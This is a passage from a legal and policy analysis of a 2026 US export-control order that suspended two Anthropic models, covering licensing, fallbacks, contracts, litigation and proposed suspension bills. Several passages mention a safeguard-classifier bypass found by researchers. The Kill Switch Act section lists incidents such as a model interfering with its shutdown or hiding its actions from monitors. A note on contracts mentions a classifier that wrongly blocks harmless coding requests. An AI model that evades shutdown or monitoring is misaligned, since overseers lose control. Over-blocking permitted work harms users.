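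Getting licenses would have taken much more work. The letter told Anthropic to apply, but the application form is designed for an employer that knows the person concerned. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allows only one foreign person per application, and BIS returns any that names more. Anthropic would have had to file 24 applications for Lakeside's visa holders alone. The Toronto office would probably have needed only one more, because sending something to an office in Canada is an ordinary export.

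Each of the 24 applications would have included a passport, a visa, a work permit and a resume. BIS wants the resume to cover education, jobs, publications and military service, including rank, and to explain any gaps. It also asks for a technology control plan, which sets out how the company will keep the technology from people the license doesn't cover. In older guidance, BIS expects the plan to include a commitment from management and to cover physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

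Identifying the models on the form would have been especially difficult. BIS tells applicants to identify the technology by its code on the Commerce Control List and "not by trade name", but Lutnick had identified the models only by trade name, and the list had no working code for them.

BIS normally approves these applications if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts its conditions, a more lenient policy than the presumption of denial in section 744.22. After approval, the applicant must report every year on the person's visa and job. The license lapses if the visa does, and becomes unnecessary if the person gets a green card. This paperwork is reasonable for an engineer who will spend three years designing a controlled chip, but few companies would do it 24 times for a subscription that Commerce might release from controls two weeks later, as it did in this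 case for the organizations on its list.

### Foreign staff at the developer

Anthropic's own foreign employees pose a different problem because some of them work on the model itself. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that many of the company's staff are foreign nationals. The order also alarmed Anthropic's competitors. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

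A developer has to sort these employees by what they do as well as by their status. As the Harvard Law Review essay argues, the legal case for requiring a license is strongest for engineers who work directly with the weights. A developer can remove these engineers' permission to open or copy the files, but it can't take back what they already know. It also has to watch code reviews and design meetings, because explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as releasing it.

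Other employees only send questions to the model, for example to test it or to write code with it. The legal case for restricting their access is as doubtful as it is for customers, but the letter made no distinction, so a cautious developer would cut them off too. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading of the letter, foreign employees who maintain a developer's AI infrastructure could also need licenses, even when they work outside the United States.

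Access restrictions are hardest to apply to people who repair safeguards. The classifiers on Fable 5 are separate systems, so an engineer on a visa could in principle help build a new one from written examples without touching the model. But someone then has to run Fable 5 behind the new classifier and try to get past it. The government wanted Anthropic to close a bypass, but its order barred some of the people best placed to check the fix. The June 26 exemption helped only partly, because it did not cover Fable 5.

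Anthropic trained an improved classifier before the controls ended, so the order did not make the repair impossible. It is unclear how much of that work citizens and permanent residents did. Another developer could prepare by ensuring its on-call repair team always includes enough people whom such an order would not bar. It should choose them from existing staff and count green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, because the Justice Department warns against hiring citizens for this purpose. Commerce could solve the problem more simply by exempting repair staff in the first letter.

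### One company on three dates

Counting Lakeside's lawful users requires assuming that the order validly applies to hosted access and that BIS grants no licenses. It also requires assuming that Lakeside is an American corporation that directly employs all 212 people, and that apart from the visa holders and green-card holders, the remaining 166 US staff are citizens. The final assumptions are that none of the visa holders is a protected person, the Toronto developers are all Canadian citizens without green cards, and nobody travels.

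| Lawful users of Mythos 5 | US citizens | Green-card holders | Visa holders | Toronto | Total | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After June 12 | 166 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 176 | 0 |
| After June 26, on the approved list | 166 | 10 | 24 | 12 | 212 | Up to 212, as Anthropic restores access |
| After June 26, not on the list | 166 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 176 | 0 |
| After June 30, on the list | 166 | 10 | 24 | 12 | 212 | Up to 212 |
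| After June 30, not on the list | 166 | 10 | 24 | 12 | 212 | 0, until Anthropic extends access |

The list mattered legally for 36 people, but in practice access to the model depended on it for all 212. Their access still depended on the list after June 30, when the law no longer barred anyone at Lakeside.

The total for a listed company also depends on which legal entity employs each worker. According to the wording Semafor published, Lutnick exempted the listed organizations "and their foreign national employees". If a separate Canadian subsidiary employs the 12 developers and the list names only the American parent, they may not qualify, which would reduce the total to 200. If a staffing agency employs six of the visa holders, a strict reading excludes those six as well. A company that expects to be on such a list should check that the government has the names of all its subsidiaries.

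The count for Fable 5 stayed at 176 until June 30, whether or not Lakeside was on the list, because Lutnick's second letter did not lift the requirement for that model.

### Fallback models

Willison's script received an error message that Fable 5 was unavailable and that the user should switch to Opus 4.8. A person can follow that advice, but a program usually stops unless someone has programmed a fallback. Zheng shows Vercel's customers how to set an ordered list of models, so the gateway tries Opus 4.8 and then Claude Sonnet 5 if Anthropic refuses a request to Fable 5.

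The list was meant for refusals, which became more common after Anthropic tightened its classifiers. A shutdown can produce a different error, so customers should test that their fallback handles both. A refusal can also cost money if a safeguard blocks the request partway through a response, because AWS bills for the text the model has already produced. AWS doesn't bill for requests blocked before the model starts.

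Both fallbacks in Zheng's example are Anthropic models. They would have been enough in June, because the letter named two products, but they would not help if the government or an outage affected Anthropic as a whole. A hospital supplier like Lakeside should therefore have a model from another developer ready too. If that model is equally strong, a published control based on capability could cover both at once, so a weaker model that can do the essential work is a safer last resort.

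A replacement model may also be unacceptable even if it runs. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check, before they switch, their promises to their own clients, data-handling rules and any testing that regulators require. For example, Lakeside might have told a hospital which model processes its records, or tested its product with only one model. It should settle these questions while the first model is still working.

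Lakeside needs an inventory of everything that depends on a frontier model. Each entry should give the exact model name, the supplier, the people who can use it, the fallback, and the employee who can switch it off. The export lawyer can use the inventory to see who can reach the model, and the engineer can use it to see what will break if the model becomes unavailable. It has to include the suppliers' suppliers, because a sales tool that uses Fable 5 through a gateway will fail if Fable 5 does.

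### Contracts

Service agreements usually give customers credits for short outages and may let them terminate after a very long one, but Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day shutdown in June was neither. The firm recommends separate terms for government-ordered suspensions, with remedies that increase as the suspension continues. The customer would first get notice, then lower fees and help moving to another model, and eventually a right to terminate.

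Lakeside needs matching terms with its hospitals. If it has promised them a service that depends on Mythos 5, an order against Anthropic could put Lakeside in breach of contract. An ordinary force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent performance, may mention government action without covering an order addressed to that party's supplier. The clause should specify whether such an order pauses Lakeside's deadlines and how soon Lakeside must provide a substitute.

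The model that comes back may also differ from the one the customer bought. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Spencer Fane suggests that contracts should settle whether such a change is material to the service. It might well be for a company that uses the model mainly to debug code. The contract should also settle who pays for new safeguards that a government demands.

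Spencer Fane's most ambitious proposal is for developers to promise customers that no export control action is pending or threatened against their models, and to tell them promptly if that changes. Had Anthropic made this promise by early June, it might have had to warn its customers before launching Fable 5 if the White House did threaten export controls over SK Telecom, which a source close to Anthropic denies. Developers will probably resist making such a promise because officials may want their warnings kept private, and only the largest customers have much chance of getting it. A smaller company like Lakeside can at least ask for notice on the day an order arrives, and keep a working fallback in case the notice comes too late.

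## Review by courts and Congress

Contracts and fallback models help a customer cope with an order like Lutnick's. A customer that thinks such an order is unlawful can also sue. One did, but the government withdrew the order before any court ruled on it.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic had the clearest right to contest the order, because Lutnick had addressed it to the company and threatened penalties, but Anthropic did not sue. A customer could sue if it could show that the order had harmed it and that a court could undo the harm. Users abroad had a weaker position, because foreigners outside the United States generally cannot invoke the US Constitution and would have had to rely on statutes. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that one such user, Britain's AI Security Institute, lost both models while evaluating them.

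Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for attorneys, was a better plaintiff than most. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* lists Lutnick among the defendants.

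Legion asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. Courts grant such injunctions only to prevent harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. Legion therefore called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain ground lost in such a fast-moving field. It is hard to accept that the harm was existential, since Legion had been able to use Fable 5 for three days at most and still had Opus 4.8, but the claim that its engineers had lost an important tool is easier to believe.

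Legion also had to show that the government, not Anthropic, had caused the loss. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access." This is clearly true of the Canadian developers, whom the letter barred. Commerce could have replied that Anthropic chose to cut off Legion's American staff too, though Anthropic had so little time to comply that it hardly had a choice.

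According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, the emergency powers act IEEPA, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which people normally challenge federal agencies. Legion also disputed that giving someone access to a model "releases" it. MLex's summary mentions no separate constitutional claim.

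Another of its arguments, that no export classification covers access to hosted models, is weaker than it sounds because Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not BIS has listed it.

Lutnick did not cite IEEPA, but Legion relied on that statute's protection for "informational materials", which also limits controls under section 4817. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the model and its answers arguably qualify as such materials.

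### Why the case ended without a ruling

Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so it had not yet had to defend the order. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order may not be impartial.

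Under the mootness doctrine, federal courts decide only live disputes. Once Fable 5 was available again, an injunction would have changed nothing for Legion, and the APA does not allow money damages for the lost days. Legion could have argued two exceptions to mootness.

The first exception covers disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The plaintiff has to show that this kind of government action ends too soon to be fully litigated and that it can reasonably expect to face the same action again. Legion could point out that it still depended on Anthropic and that Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls. The government's best answer would have been that the order had no end date. License requirements can last for years, so they are not inherently short, even though this one was.

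Voluntary cessation, the second exception, looks more promising. A defendant can't end a case by stopping the challenged conduct unless it shows that it is not reasonably likely to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from the No Fly List and declared that, on current information, it would not put him back. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this assurance, which was stronger than Lutnick's, was not enough to end the man's case.

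Legion had little commercial reason to test either exception once it had the model back. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion", according to Spencer Fane. But a small company has to pay for such a case itself. A plaintiff that voluntarily drops its first suit can usually file again, so Legion could probably return to court if Commerce issued a new order.

### What export control law leaves to the courts

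Even an order that lasted longer would have been hard to challenge. Section 4821 of Title 50, part of ECRA, exempts export control functions from the APA's rules on agency decision-making and judicial review. A plaintiff therefore can't use the APA to argue that an order was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Section 4821 does not remove the public comment period in section 4817, because ECRA itself requires it.

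A plaintiff can still argue that officials acted outside their legal powers. The leading example is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), in which a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to add it to a list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements. The federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind the court where Legion sued, required the company to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The company failed to win a preliminary injunction.

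This standard changes which arguments against the June order are useful. The mismatch between a worldwide control and the ten countries in section 744.22 is embarrassing for Commerce, but those countries appear in a regulation, not the statute. A judge who finds the other reading plausible may reject the argument that using a model isn't an export, even if that argument is right.

The ban on controlling informational materials fits the standard better because Congress wrote it as a flat prohibition, but it limits only section 4817. If Legion had won on that point, Commerce could still have relied on section 744.22, which implements a different part of ECRA.

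Judges also tend to defer to officials' predictions about national security, especially when the evidence is secret. Government lawyers could have given a judge classified material that neither Legion nor Anthropic would have seen.

A developer has further reasons not to sue. Anthropic was negotiating with the officials who could restore its models, and a lawsuit might have ended those talks. Asked about Legion's case, the company said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. The talks led to Fable 5's restoration in 18 days, and few lawsuits could have been as fast.

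Anthropic was willing to sue in some cases, since it was already fighting the Defense Department in court over a permanent measure that officials showed little sign of lifting.

### How a court examined another action against Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system.

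The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor on August 27 in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and violated the supply chain statute, and that the designation was arbitrary. Anthropic lost its claim that officials had exceeded their constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

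The judge accepted that officials deserve deference on national security, but she still compared their reasons with the record. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access or change its models once they were running on the department's systems, and the government retreated from the claim.

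Officials' behavior also undercut their stated fear. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The statute also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record did not show which alternatives he had considered.

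It is unclear whether the government has appealed. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic was also litigating the dispute in Washington, so the California judgment may not settle it.

A court reviewing the June order would have had less room for this kind of scrutiny. Anthropic's statutory victories in California relied on APA review, which section 4821 removes for export controls. The constitutional claims do not depend on the APA.

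### Constitutional claims against an export order

Anthropic could have argued that Lutnick denied it due process by ordering the models offline without a hearing. The government may sometimes act first in an emergency and hear objections later, and officials would have cited the newly reported bypass. But Lutnick didn't offer a later hearing either, which is much harder to defend for a requirement with no end date.

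Customers have a weaker version of this claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government ended their home's eligibility for public funds, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A claim based on Legion's contractual right to use Fable 5 might have faced the same objection, at least for its American staff.

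A free speech claim would have raised newer questions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged the export rules on encryption, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But he wanted to publish his own programs, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights private. A customer might more naturally claim a right to receive the model's answers, though a court would first have to decide whether those answers count as speech.

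Retaliation would probably have been Anthropic's most serious constitutional claim. Officials had recently punished the company for its public criticism, and in June they restricted only its models, though Anthropic said rivals' models could find the same flaws. The government's likely defense is that it would have acted anyway because of the bypass. In the Pentagon case, officials attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and complained in writing about its conduct in the press. Nobody has produced similar evidence about Lutnick's motives, and the August judgment does not provide any.

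### The House letter

Members of Congress could ask questions without proving a legal injury. On June 18, four House members wrote to Lutnick: Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California, and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida. Duncan (2026) notes in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that Liccardo represents much of Silicon Valley and that Obernolte is a leading Republican voice on AI.

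The Members of Congress asked twelve questions, which fall into five groups:

- **Legal basis:** which authorities Commerce used, and whether it had followed the required interagency and public process.
- **Evidence:** the facts behind the military-intelligence risk, the tests officials relied on, and who took part in them.
- **Other developers:** whether other models had the same capability, and whether their makers would get similar letters.
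- **Dealings with Anthropic:** when officials first raised their concerns, and whether they gave the company a chance to fix the problem.
- **Restoring access:** the criteria and timelines for lifting the requirement or granting a license, and who would decide.

They asked for a response by June 26. Lutnick exempted the approved list that day, but it is unclear whether he answered the letter. Kessler answered the question about interagency review when testifying in July. Lutnick's letters also made fairly clear who could restore access. The criteria he used and the tests behind the order remain undisclosed.

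Individual members can ask such questions but can't compel answers, while a committee can issue subpoenas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. A Democratic committee chair could then demand the evaluation Kessler cited. Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. The hearing arises from a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China, but the committee also oversees export controls and could ask about the June order.

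### Two bills on suspending models

House members introduced two bills on July 23 that would give officials an explicit power to suspend an AI model. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The table compares the bills, as first drafted, with the June order.

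| | June order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the head of CISA |
| What justifies an order | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already occurred |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | None stated |
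| Appeal to the agency | None offered | Hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order | Petition within 48 hours, decided within five days |
| Court review | No APA review; narrow claims only | Constitutional claims at any time; ordinary review of final orders | Appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), "catastrophic" in the FRONTIER Act means that a model poses a foreseeable risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. One way a model can qualify is by giving someone assistance "not otherwise publicly available" in developing a cyber weapon. Anthropic's tests of other models would therefore have been central to a dispute over Fable 5, because the bypass that Amazon found would not have justified an order by itself if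 public models could give the same help.

The Secretary could limit an order to particular people, uses or ways of accessing the model. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Under these rules, House members would have had answers to several of their questions on the first day.

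But the bill would not have guaranteed Anthropic a court ruling in June. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, so an 18-day suspension could begin and end without ordinary court review, much as the June suspension did. The developer would at least see the information behind the order, and the 45-day limit would prevent a provisional order from continuing indefinitely.

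Another clause would make the bill the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to stop an official who tried another route. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, so it might apply even to an informal request like the one OpenAI received. But Lutnick justified his letter by the risk of diversion to foreign spies, and a future Secretary could argue that the clause doesn't cover that risk and use export controls again.

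The Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after an incident such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths through conduct nobody intended. The bill excludes events during structured testing, so the bypass that Amazon's researchers found would probably not have qualified. The bill also lacks a clause like the FRONTIER Act's, so export controls would remain available for such cases.

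Its technical requirements might still have helped in June. Large developers would have to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, as well as shut a model down completely. Anthropic would not have known from this which users were Canadian, but a narrower order would have been easier to carry out. A developer that received an order would also have to notify users as far as practicable, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating the order.

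Anthropic has said it supports giving the government a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that than the Kill Switch Act does, because it would let officials act before anyone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would also serve Anthropic's interests, since the company would gain a hearing, a time limit and some protection against another letter, and its rivals would face the same rules. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner calls for more safeguards on any such power, including court review and possibly a way for Congress to override an order.

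### Where the legislation stands

Neither bill has become law. By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two committees on July 23. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one supporter, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote that month and wanted to add language on containing AI systems. Even committee approval might not have led to a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

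Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have blocked states from adding certain obligations for frontier developers, but the new one does not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill.

Two competing proposals appeared in the week of December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create an actual licensing system by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block unacceptably dangerous releases.

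Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. For more than a year, officials could therefore stop a model before most of the new system for evaluating it existed.
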